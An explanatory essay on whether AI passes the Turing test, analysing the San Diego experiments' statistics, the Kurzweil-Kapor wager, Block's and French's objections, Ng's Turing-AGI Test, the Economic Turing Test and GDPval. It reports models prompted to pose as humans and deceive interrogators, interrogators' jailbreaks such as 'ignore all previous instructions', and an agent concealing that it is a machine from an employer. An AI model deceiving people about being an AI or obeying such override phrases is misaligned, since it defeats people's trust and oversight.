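| GPT-4.5, persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59.3% |
| LLaMa, persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 56% | 55.6% |
| LLaMa, minimal | 26.4% | 47.1% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 27.7% | 42.1% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 23% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 16.7% | 25.4% | 21% | – |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in nearly three out of four games when it used the persona, but in slightly more than one in three with the minimal prompt.

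The students were better than the online participants at telling each machine from a human. Jones and Bergen suggest that this was because the students had more in common with their human witnesses and could ask about the latest slang or places to eat on campus. The students also asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but they did better than the online group with all but one type of question, so their choice of questions can't explain the whole difference.

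The 15-minute experiment had 205 new participants from Prolific and 396 games, and interrogators couldn't stop early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place. The fall in win rate from 75.5% to 59.3% could come from the change of model, the extra time, or both. LLaMa is the only language model that played at both lengths. Its win rate among online participants fell from 64.7% to 55.6%, a difference of about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Jones and Bergen conclude that time pressure did not produce the original passes. Their results support this because neither model's win rate fell below 50%, though extra time may still help the judges somewhat.

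### Testing a win rate against chance

An interrogator who guesses at random picks the machine half the time. To find out whether a win rate differs from 50% by more than luck would explain, one can compare wins with losses. GPT-4.5 with the persona had 111 wins and 36 losses among the online participants:

z = ln(111/36) / √(1/111 + 1/36) = 1.126 / 0.1918 = 5.87

The numerator is the logarithm of the odds of winning, which is zero when wins equal losses. The denominator is its standard error, roughly how much the numerator would vary by luck across repeated experiments. The result matches the published one and puts GPT-4.5 almost six standard errors above an even score. Random guessing would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 million experiments. Among students, the same formula gives 3.86, which is also far beyond chance. No interrogator met the same model with the persona prompt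 twice, so a few gullible people couldn't have produced these results by voting for it repeatedly.

### The weakness of the pass mark

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, so it did not have to beat people. They acknowledge the problem that a machine passes under this standard when researchers fail to detect a significant shortfall. If bored interrogators guessed at random, every machine would pass.

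ELIZA's results rule out that explanation, because both groups identified it as the machine far more often than chance. The students' results with the minimal prompt are even better evidence that the judges were paying attention. The students identified GPT-4.5 and LLaMa in more than 70% of those games, although both models write far more fluently than ELIZA.

The result also depends on sample size, which no check on the judges can correct. LLaMa with the persona won 49 of 108 games against students, or 45.4%. This gives z = -0.96, so chance could easily explain the shortfall from 50%, and LLaMa passed. If the same machine had won 45.4% of 1,000 games with the same judges, z would have been about -2.9 and it would have failed.

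Even with 108 games, LLaMa passed only narrowly. Because a pass by either model would have been news, Jones and Bergen made the test stricter by halving the p-values, so that a shortfall in wins would more easily count as significant. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if interrogators were only guessing, and 0.05 is the usual cut-off. Halving reduced LLaMa's p-value from 0.17 to 0.08. By the same formula, it would have been below 0.05 if LLaMa had won 47 games instead of 49.

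The halving also matters for GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt, which won 32 of 76 games against online participants (z = -1.37). The preprint describes the same one-sided test, which looks only for a shortfall, and gives a p-value of 0.17, halved to 0.09. But 0.17 is the two-sided value for that z, which counts deviations in both directions. The one-sided value is about 0.085, and half of that is 0.043, so GPT-4.5 would fail. The claim that online participants couldn't tell GPT-4.5 without the persona from a person therefore depends on whether the two-sided or the one-sided p-value is halved.

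### What a margin fixed in advance would add

Researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether two things are practically the same. Before collecting data, they state the largest difference they would accept as negligible. They then run two one-sided tests to rule out a larger difference in either direction. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that engineers have shrunk to save memory. It points out that failing to find a difference doesn't prove equivalence, because a small enough evaluation can't detect any difference.

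Suppose the margin is 10 percentage points, so a machine must be shown to win between 40% and 60% of games. With the usual 5% error rate for each test, the 90% confidence interval for the win rate must lie entirely within that range. For LLaMa's 45.4%, the two criteria give opposite answers:

| Number of games | z | Not significantly below 50%? | 90% interval | Shown to be within 10 points of 50%? |
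|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | -0.96 | Yes, so it passes | 37.5% to 53.3% | No |
| 1,000 | -2.9 | No, so it fails | 42.8% to 48.0% | Yes |

Under the original mark, a machine that is even slightly worse than people will fail once there are enough games. With a margin, extra games help any machine whose true win rate is within the margin, and a researcher can't help a machine pass by running a small study. The margin also determines how many games are needed. If a machine's true win rate were exactly 50%, it would take about 214 games to have an 80% chance of showing that it is within 10 points, and about 860 for 5 points. No machine played that many games with either group.

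Someone still has to choose the margin. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which compares language models with people who label data, bases the margin on how much those people differ from one another. A Turing test could do something similar, because some human witnesses are more convincing than others. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the smallest margin that the data support. For LLaMa against the students, that margin would be about 12.5 points.

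GPT-4.5 would also fail a full equivalence test, because it won too often. It was strictly distinguishable from a human, since an interrogator who always picked the less human-seeming witness as the human would have been right in 73% of games. But a machine shouldn't fail a test of passing for human because people believe it too readily, so only the lower limit seems relevant. With that limit at 40%, every result with the persona still passes except LLaMa's against the students. None of the results with the minimal prompt passes, including the two from online participants that Jones and Bergen counted as indistinguishable from human. This separates the two prompts more clearly than the published results do, and makes the persona look more important.

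### Turing's 30%

Much of the public argument about passing uses a lower threshold of 30%. It comes from Turing's prediction that by about the year 2000, interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time, so the machine would win at least 30%. The 2014 claim that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the test rested on its convincing 33% of the judges, according to *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025). But Turing was making a forecast, not setting a pass mark, and *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) notes that he set no strict numerical threshold.

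Without the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both exceeded 30% overall, at 36% and 38%. Both were below 30% among the students, and GPT-4.5's overall figure is only about 1.4 standard errors above 30%. Still, Turing's forecast has come true, a quarter of a century late and with much larger machines. Storing LLaMa-3.1-405B's 405 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes over 6,000 times the capacity he had in mind.

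The 30% mark is too low to show that interrogators can't tell a machine from a person, because a machine can pass even if they are right more than twice as often as they are wrong. ELIZA won 20 of its 73 games against online participants, two fewer than it needed to pass. The two San Diego researchers had already doubted the mark in an earlier study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), in which some versions of GPT-4 reached 30% but none did as well as the human witnesses.

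Turing's original standard was how often interrogators go wrong when a man imitates a woman, which the San Diego experiments did not measure. Jones and Bergen used 50% instead, which is reasonable when both witnesses are trying to show that they are human. Other researchers have tried to follow Turing's instructions more closely. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo failed a three-player test with no time limit.

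### What the judges asked and relied on

Turing liked the question-and-answer format because it could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", but the interrogators in San Diego mostly made small talk.

| What interrogators did | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details | 61% |
| Questions about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences | 50% |
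| Asked directly whether the witness was human | 19% |
| Tested awareness of the situation, such as the weather or the game's screen | 13% |
| Tested knowledge or reasoning, including current events | 12% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an interrogator could do several of these things in one game. GPT-4o sorted the conversations into categories, and Jones and Bergen cite earlier studies in which it agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

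Interrogators did best when they typed something strange or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few tried either, and those who did may have been better judges to begin with. Questions about the weather or about human experiences, such as being in love, were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because people have written so much about such experiences that a model can easily imitate them.

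The interrogators' most common reasons for their verdicts concerned language (27% of reasons), such as a typo or an informal phrase. Another 23% concerned how the conversation went, such as whether a witness avoided questions. Many interrogators relied on a feeling. They rarely mentioned intelligence in the ordinary sense, and it could count against a witness. One interrogator decided that a witness was human because "they didn't know something that any AI should know". Verdicts based on a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate, so to pass, a model has to pretend not to know things, much as Turing's witness got the sum wrong.

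Interrogators who knew a lot about language models or used chatbots every day were no better at telling the machine from the human. More confident interrogators were more often right against ELIZA but more often wrong against GPT-4.5 with the persona.

### Humanlikeness and intelligence

Jones and Bergen concluded in the preprint that the Turing test is fundamentally a test of humanlikeness and not a direct test of intelligence. In the journal they call this "one interpretation", but they give the same explanation for it. They say that intelligence was probably the main thing machines lacked to seem human in 1950, but computers have since become very good at arithmetic and chess, so people now look for other signs of being human. In UC San Diego's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a person would, which he doesn't think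 is the kind of intelligence Turing was imagining.

The test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human and how badly it fits the interrogator's idea of an AI. Real people vary, and some type stiffly or dodge questions, so a machine that matches the stereotype of a human can seem more human than most of them. Interrogators' expectations also explain many of ELIZA's wins. Some interrogators took it for a person because it was sarcastic, unhelpful or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. The ELIZA effect is therefore only part of the explanation, because some of these people were reasoning from what they knew about chatbots.

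The results show that the score is only loosely related to intelligence. GPT-4o, which can write working programs and explain a contract, scored 21%, while ELIZA, which follows a short list of rules, scored 23%. Failing the test is therefore very weak evidence that a machine is not intelligent. The same model, GPT-4.5, went from 36% to 73% when only its instructions changed.

Passing the test is still some evidence of general intelligence. GPT-4.5 kept up an ordinary conversation with strangers who were looking for mistakes, and they usually judged it, rather than the real person, to be the human. Older machines couldn't do this, and an artificial general intelligence should be able to. But AGI also requires breadth, which these games hardly tested. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only about one game in eight, and a typical five-minute game left room for only a few questions.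 Jones and Bergen say the test should count alongside other kinds of evidence. They are more confident that a model can take a person's place in a short online chat without the other party noticing. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models" and says they seem to be very good at it.

### Whether the persona prompt discredits the pass

Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, says the high scores depended entirely on the persona and lists this as a limitation. Some critics go further and say that the people who wrote the prompt deserve the credit, arguing that they worked out what would fool an interrogator and the model only followed instructions.

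Jones and Bergen dismiss this in the preprint as "a distinction without a difference" and give a fuller reply in the journal. Every AI system needs some instructions, and people wrote ELIZA's too. A language model with no prompt at all would fail for the trivial reason that it would say it was an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave like the 19-year-old by default, so that it needed no prompt. It's hard to see why that should change anyone's opinion of its intelligence.

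Turing's paper supports them on the rules. He restated his question as whether a computer could play the game well, given enough storage and speed and "an appropriate programme". He put no limit on what the programmers could write, so under the rules of his test, using a persona is no more cheating than using any other program.

The objection is stronger if the question is whether the model is generally intelligent. The minimal prompt stated that GPT-4.5 was in a Turing test, gave the rules and offered advice about short messages, but the model still didn't work out what sort of person to be. Jones and Bergen accept in the journal that this matters, because it suggests that even very capable models can't easily infer what will seem human. Bergen says in the UC San Diego announcement that the models can appear humanlike, but may be less able to "figure out what it would take". The man in Turing's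 original game has to decide for himself what a woman would say. Someone who counts that kind of planning as part of general intelligence should credit the model only with carrying out the plan.

Another objection is that this persona makes the test easy, because a shy teenager who answers in five words and admits to knowing little has few chances to make a mistake. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* says that one pass, achieved with a specially designed prompt, only showed that AI can be optimised for "a very simple version of the Turing test".

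Jones and Bergen answer that a model might fail for superficial reasons but couldn't pass by superficial tricks alone, because in a three-party game it has to seem more human than at least half of the people it meets. This doesn't quite follow, because if an interrogator decides by typing style, a model that leaves out its apostrophes can beat a person who puts them in. The comparison with a real person is then as superficial as the trick. Interrogators cited language more than anything else, so this probably happened in some games, though nobody knows how many.

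Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. An experiment could test this by giving human witnesses those instructions. If interrogators then picked GPT-4.5 as the human 50% of the time, its lead over real people would have come from the character. If they picked it well below 50% of the time, they would have been able to tell the model from a person when both played the same part.

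## Stricter imitation tests: longer talks, expert judges, real tasks

A machine can get through five minutes of small talk by posing as a shy teenager who answers in five words, but that might not work for two hours. Turing's fifty-year forecast was for five minutes of questions, and he expected it to be much longer before a machine passed a harder test. In a 1952 radio discussion, according to *A Rigorous Turing Test*, he put the first pass "at least 100 years" away. Others have since tried to make the test harder by lengthening the conversation, choosing the judges differently, or giving the machine a job to do.

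### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

The best-known long version of the Turing test comes from a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thinks a computer will pass by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who thinks none will. They staked 20,000 dollars, which will go to a charity of the winner's choice (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules for the bet. A committee with one member from each side and one neutral member picks three judges, who need not be experts, and three people for the computer to match, called "human foils". Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text for two hours each, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews, 6 of them with the computer. A session has at least three trials. An interrogator who divided a five-minute San Diego game equally had two and a half minutes with the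 machine, so a judge in the wager has 48 times as long.

The computer must meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges say it is human.
2. Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank equals or exceeds the median rank of at least two foils.

The second condition is easier to follow with some invented rankings:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
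|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Foil B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Foil C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Here the computer ties with foil B and beats foil C, so it meets the condition although no judge ranked it the most human. The ranking protects Kapor against trusting judges, who might call all four candidates human. Kurzweil has no similar protection against suspicious judges, because the computer fails if they call every candidate a machine, even if they all rank it first.

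The long interviews limit each trial to three verdicts on the computer, which makes the result less reliable statistically. If each judge independently has a probability p of calling the computer human, the probability that at least two do so is 3p² − 2p³. A machine that fools each judge 30% of the time would meet the first condition in about 22% of trials, and a machine that fools them 70% of the time would miss it just as often. Kurzweil's general rules do not specify how many of the three trials the computer must pass, so the committee would have to decide. The weaker machine would meet the first condition in 52% of sessions if one trial were enough, but in 1% if it had to pass all three.

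### Where the wager stands, and the problem of honesty

The bet runs to the end of 2029, and nobody appears to have held a session under its rules. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found Eugene Goostman lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. In the San Diego tests, people took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games, but the games were far too short to settle the bet. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the bet's outcome. In late October 2025 the page listed 525 forecasters and an 85% chance that a computer would pass.

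A computer could still fail for a reason unrelated to intelligence. It has no childhood, so when a judge asks about one, it must make something up or give itself away. The rules allow invented histories, but developers generally train chatbots to admit that they are AI. A commenter on *AGI When?*, a forecasting question about a demanding Turing test, thinks that nobody will ever train an AI to lie as much as the test requires, and that Kurzweil should therefore lose by the letter of the bet. The commenter also recalls a suggestion that Kapor would violate the spirit of the bet if he claimed victory on the grounds that the computer was obviously smarter than a person.

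The prediction that nobody will build such a liar seems too strong. In San Diego, a written prompt was enough to get GPT-4.5 and LLaMa to pose as people, and anyone with enough hardware can retrain LLaMa, because Meta publishes its parameters. Keeping up a false biography for two hours with each of three judges is harder, though, and a model that could do it might refuse to. Kurzweil and Kapor can agree to change the rules if they find them inconsistent with Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence, so they could make an exception for a computer that fails only because it tells the truth.

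### Two studies in which the machine failed

Two experiments with older models produced very different results from the San Diego experiments. In the first, Restrepo Echavarría ran ten three-player games of seven minutes each, and interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of them. Random guessing would produce at least nine correct answers with a probability of 11 in 1,024, or 1.1%. The interrogators explained that the machine had, in effect, answered more intelligently than the person. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputes the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails the test. Ten short games with a single prompt provide little evidence.

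The second experiment is more careful. Temtsin and colleagues, including Diane Proudfoot, tested GPT-4-Turbo at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand with no time limit. They also ran Turing's original game, in which a man imitates a woman, to measure how often people fool an interrogator. Players sat in separate rooms on campus, and each of the 185 participants played only once. Because Turing said in 1952 that the judge "should not be expert" about machines, the researchers kept computer scientists and philosophers out of the games with GPT-4-Turbo.

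| | Machine imitates a human | Man imitates a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 37 | 37 |
| Interrogator was right | 36 (97%) | 16 (43%) |
| Imitator won | 1 (3%) | 21 (57%) |
| Median length | 12 minutes | 24 minutes |

Interrogators chose wrongly 21 times with the men and once with GPT-4-Turbo, so the machine clearly failed by Turing's own standard. Their accuracy against the men was not significantly different from 50%, which suggests that the 50% mark in San Diego was a fair substitute. With only 37 games, however, the interrogators' true accuracy against the men could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 59%.

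Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why models have passed elsewhere. Their own data offer little support for this, because the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right. But the data can't rule it out either, because interrogators stopped when they had made up their minds, and they misidentified the computer only once. The 15-minute games in San Diego are more informative. GPT-5 with a persona won 59% of them, even though most of the Canterbury interrogators needed less than 15 minutes to identify GPT-4-Turbo.

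The choice of model and prompt probably matters more. GPT-4-Turbo came out in 2023, and it was instructed to use formal language with frequent grammatical errors, a combination that is unusual in a student's chat messages. San Diego interrogators also identified GPT-4o, which had no persona, as a machine in most of its games. Temtsin and colleagues think their result may extend to other language models because progress has become incremental, and that it may take several more generations before the experiment is worth repeating. But the Canterbury result covers only GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI has long since replaced, and the scores of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are a good reason to repeat the experiment now.

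For a repeat that needs a planned time slot, they advise allowing about 23 minutes for the computer game, which would have been long enough for 90% of theirs, and letting interrogators continue if they want longer. A machine can exploit any fixed limit by writing long replies, which leave less time for questions.

### Paid and expert interrogators

More recent studies have used newer models, but without the long live interrogation that Kurzweil had in mind. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) recruited paid interrogators through Prolific to judge responses written by people and by GPT-4, and later by people and by GPT-5. The two models also served as interrogators. The human material for the GPT-5 comparison came from people who took the Strange Stories test, in which people explain why characters say things they don't literally mean. Because the judges read prepared answers, they could not ask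 follow-up questions when an answer seemed suspicious. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which tests language models as judges on 557 pairs of San Diego conversations, has the same limitation.

There is even less evidence about expert judges. In San Diego, people who said they knew a lot about language models did no better than others, but they may not have practised telling models from humans. An expert would probably try the strange messages and "jailbreaks" that worked best there. Researchers could test whether practice helps by training one group of interrogators, with feedback after each game, and comparing them with an untrained group against the same model.

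If the trained group did better, it would still matter how they caught the model, which the wager's verdict would not show. A successful jailbreak reveals a weakness in the model's training, but a person might be just as easy to distract or manipulate in some other way. If the model contradicts what it said an hour earlier, the judge has found a failure of memory or consistency, which bears more directly on general intelligence.

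### Block's look-up table

Even a very long conversation with expert judges might not be enough to prove intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine could pass a test of any fixed length with no intelligence at all. His imaginary machine works like this:

1. Fix the length of the test at, say, one hour. People can type only so fast, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite.
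2. Programmers write down every possible conversation in which the machine's side makes sense, whatever the judge types. They store all of these in the machine.
3. The judge types a first message. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that message, picks one, and sends the reply it contains.
4. The judge types a second message. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three messages so far, picks one, and sends the next reply.
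5. It repeats this until the hour is up.

The machine would talk as sensibly as its programmers, but it would only be looking up its replies in a table. Block concluded that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. A longer test wouldn't rule out such a machine, since the programmers could in principle write a longer table.

The usual reply is that no such table could exist. Suppose a judge chooses among a million possible messages at each turn, which is a very low estimate. After 14 messages there are 10⁸⁴ possible sequences, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argues in detail that a memorising machine that obeyed the laws of physics could pass only a very short test. Proudfoot's reading of Turing excludes the table for the same reason.

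Defenders of Block answer that he was attacking a definition of intelligence as behaving in a certain way, and that one imaginable exception is enough to refute a definition, even if nobody builds it.

Both sides can be right, because they are discussing different claims. The table is a counterexample to the claim that passing the test defines intelligence, but if passing is only evidence of intelligence, a machine that nobody could build is no reason to doubt a real one. The dispute about today's language models is mostly about passing as evidence. LLaMa-3.1-405B takes up about 810 gigabytes. With a million choices per turn, two messages can form 10¹² sequences, so the model could not store even a one-byte reply for each. It therefore isn't handling long conversations by looking up each whole conversation in a table.

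The calculation assumes that judges use their freedom to ask about anything, but most of the San Diego interrogators used little of it. Two hours of small talk would demand much less of a machine than two hours in which the judge moves from chess to a family quarrel and back. A machine that isn't a lookup table could also still be a large collection of narrow skills rather than a general intelligence. A longer test makes that explanation less likely only if the judge spends the extra time on new kinds of question.

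### French's objection

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French added to Block's argument about machines that pass the test by arguing that failing it proves little as well. He imagined an island where the only flying things anyone has seen are seagulls. The island's philosophers decide that something can fly if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar. Every seagull passes this test, but aeroplanes, bats and hummingbirds fail it even though they fly.

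French thought the Turing test had the same fault, and described how an interrogator could exploit it. She asks many people to rate odd things from 0 to 10, such as "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal. She then asks both witnesses the same questions and picks the one whose ratings are closer to the average as the human. People's answers depend on thousands of faint associations from a lifetime of hearing a language, eating breakfast and seeing advertisements. An intelligent being with a different life would give different ratings. French thought banning such questions wouldn't solve the problem, because most probing questions draw on the same associations.

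French assumed that a machine could acquire these associations only by living much as people do. Language models have weakened that assumption, since they learn from text written by people who have had those experiences, and questions about human experience seldom exposed them in the San Diego tests. French's technique might still work, because the interrogator relies on averages she has measured rather than hunches, but it would need a new trial with a current model.

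His conclusion about failure doesn't depend on that trial. If interrogators spotted ChatGPT-4 because its answers were too intelligent, it failed because it didn't resemble a person. Someone who thinks today's models are not AGI therefore needs better evidence than a failed imitation test, even a long one.

### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

One way to avoid French's objection is to test whether a machine can do the work people are paid to do, rather than whether it seems human. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes such a test, the "Turing-AGI Test", in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The test subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and the video-call program Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking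 calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

Ng lets the judge choose what to test, as Turing did, but the system doesn't have to pretend to be human. He says developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to benchmarks with published questions, and that any fixed set of questions covers only a small part of intelligence. A judge who can invent any task, and doesn't reveal it in advance, can test a wider range of abilities. The training period also improves on a chat because it tests whether the system can learn a job and still remember on the third day what it learned on the first.

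To run the test, somebody would have to recruit judges who understand each job, find professionals for comparison, and agree on how to score the work. Ng's letter leaves several choices open:

- **How many jobs.** He defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, but his pass condition mentions "the work task", in the singular. A system that passed as a call-centre operator might fail as a bookkeeper.
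- **Which human.** A professional with ten years' experience has an advantage over a system with one day's training. A person new to the job would be a fairer comparison if the aim is to measure learning, and the professional if the aim is to measure useful work.
- **Whether the judge knows which is which.** People may rate the same work differently when they think a machine did it. Hiding the subject's identity would prevent this, but it would bring back some of the imitation that Ng wants to avoid, especially on a video call.

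Testing twenty occupations, with five AI trials and five human trials in each and three days per trial, would take 600 days of work, not counting the scoring. Ng suggested such a competition in January 2026, and nobody appears to have held one since. He would welcome it if every system failed, because that would reduce the hype around AGI.

### The Economic Turing Test

In the Economic Turing Test, the judge is an employer. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the test in the podcast transcript *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), though he says he didn't come up with it. A company contracts an agent for one to three months to do a particular job. If the company then decides to hire the agent, and it turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that role.

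Mann extends this to the whole economy with a "market basket" of jobs, like the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. He would count AI as "transformative", a term he prefers to AGI, once agents pass for about 50% of jobs weighted by money:

share passed = total pay in the jobs passed ÷ total pay in all jobs

Weighting jobs by pay makes a large difference. In an economy where 20 people earn $200,000 each and 80 earn $40,000 each, total pay is $7.2 million. An AI that passed for only the 20 well-paid jobs would account for $4 million of that, or 56%, and would clear the threshold while failing at four jobs out of five. The weighting may be a sensible way to measure economic importance, but it measures breadth poorly. Fletcher and Khan group the test with OpenAI's Charter definition because both rest on economically valuable work. Mann says the exact threshold doesn't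 matter much.

An employer has more reason than a judge to look closely, because a wrong decision costs the employer money. Over three months, an employer also sees missed deadlines and forgotten instructions that a short test would not reveal. But employers hire and reject people for reasons unrelated to the work, so the experiment would need human contractors from the same agency to measure how often employers keep a person. If they keep only 60% of the people, the machine shouldn't need a 100% rate to pass.

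The secrecy is the hardest part to arrange. The agent would have to get through interviews, identity checks and a contract without the company learning that it was a machine, which in many places would be fraud. A model trained to be honest would also reveal what it was, as it might in Kurzweil's wager. Companies could instead agree in advance that some of their contractors might be machines, without knowing which. This would probably make them more suspicious, as it did the Loebner judges, but the human contractors would face the same suspicion, so their results would show how large its effect was.

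Nobody appears to have run the test in this form, even for one occupation. Mann mentions that automatic systems resolve 82% of customer-service requests at one firm, but that firm knows it is using AI, and people still handle the harder cases. In the same July 2025 interview, he said that Anthropic was still hiring aggressively and that AI was "not at the point" of replacing workers completely. Researchers have since tested AI on work smaller than a whole job, using finished pieces of work that professionals compare and freelance projects that a client might or might not accept.

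## GDPval: single work products judged against professionals

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". A program would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and researchers would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces his sample of 22 jobs, which includes computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. He took them from a list of more than 1,500, according to the slides for a later lecture, Nilsson's *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008). Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too hard. He answered that humans do all of those jobs, so human-level AI should be able to do them too.

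According to *What is AGI?* (2013) from MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, Nilsson later relaxed his employment test to ask whether a job could be automated, not whether it had been. One reason was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as making buggy whips did. MIRI favoured the employment test as a working definition of AGI and suggested giving machines a vocational exam for each job. It conceded that this would be a little unfair, because probably no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs.

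Nilsson argued for a single system that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate narrow program for each job, which could in principle also pass such a test. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes his argument and adopts such a system as a practical goal for AGI research.

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, published in September 2025, applies the work criterion on a smaller scale. It compares single pieces of work by language models, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet, with the work of experienced professionals. The results are relevant to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, which is also based on economically valuable work. But OpenAI presents GDPval as a measure of economic capability and sets no score at which a model would count as AGI.

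### How OpenAI built the test

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. They had GPT-4o classify each occupation's tasks, as listed in the US Department of Labor's O\*NET database, as digital or not. An occupation qualified as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency.

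This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about 3 trillion dollars a year. They include lawyers, accountants, software developers, registered nurses, concierges and police supervisors. GDPval leaves out physical work, so it can test whether a model writes a good care plan for a patient but not whether it could look after the patient.

Professionals from these occupations wrote the tasks. They had at least 4 years of experience, and 14 on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished piece of work based on the professional's job. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues used 220 of them, five for each occupation, to compare models with professionals, and published the requests and files for those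 220.

The tasks take much longer than exam questions. Professionals needed about seven hours per task on average, though half of the 220 tasks took five hours or less.

An industrial engineer quoted in the paper describes one kind of task, the redesign of a workplace. The model receives detailed drawings with exact measurements and the components it has to arrange. It must produce a plan that gives people a clear view and shortens the distances they walk. The grading works like this:

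1. The professional who wrote the task also produces a redesign, which serves as the human entry.
2. The model gets the same request and drawings and produces its own.
3. Another expert in the occupation sees the request, the drawings and both designs, without being told who made which.
4. The expert rates the model's design as better than the professional's, as good, or worse, and explains why.

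Graders spent over an hour on each comparison on average. They had no single correct answer to check against, so they could also consider style, format and appearance. Each model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model.

The human entry has an advantage here, because its author also wrote the request and knows the situation behind it.

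### The results in 2025

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 was the most accurate at tasks such as following instructions and calculating correctly, while Claude was stronger on appearance. In a separate analysis of time and cost, Patwardhan and colleagues give win rates for OpenAI's models that rise from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. These rates count only wins, not ties, so they aren't directly comparable with Claude's 47.6%.

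Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores date from 2025 and don't estimate what AI can do now. Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models had improved at a roughly constant rate. Between the releases of GPT-4o in spring 2024 and GPT-5 in summer 2025, the win rate rose by nearly two percentage points a month. If that had continued, an OpenAI model would have reached 50% in early 2026, but confirming this would require testing the newer models.

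Some of the differences had little to do with reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude won 48% of the time on PowerPoint files but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. Different occupations produce different kinds of file, so the format may not be the cause. But formatting did matter for GPT-5, which had left black squares in more than half of its PDFs. Prompting it to convert its work to images and inspect them removed the squares. Better prompting, together with other changes to the harness such as generating four versions and having GPT-5 choose the best, raised its score by about five points.

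### What a score of 50% means

A model that wins or ties exactly 50% of comparisons with professionals is slightly behind them if any of those comparisons are ties. If two equally good workers tie in 10% of comparisons and each wins half of the rest, each wins or ties 55% of the time. In general, if a share *t* of comparisons are ties, equally good workers each have a win-or-tie rate of 50% + *t*/2.

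A score of 50% also doesn't mean that the model can do half of all work. The 220 tasks come from occupations chosen because they are mostly digital. Each occupation has five tasks whatever its size, so concierges, who earn $1.8 billion a year in total, count as much as registered nurses, who earn $323 billion.

Nor would such a model save half of the time spent on these tasks, because somebody has to check its work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time needed if an expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the task alone if the result isn't good enough:

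expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time

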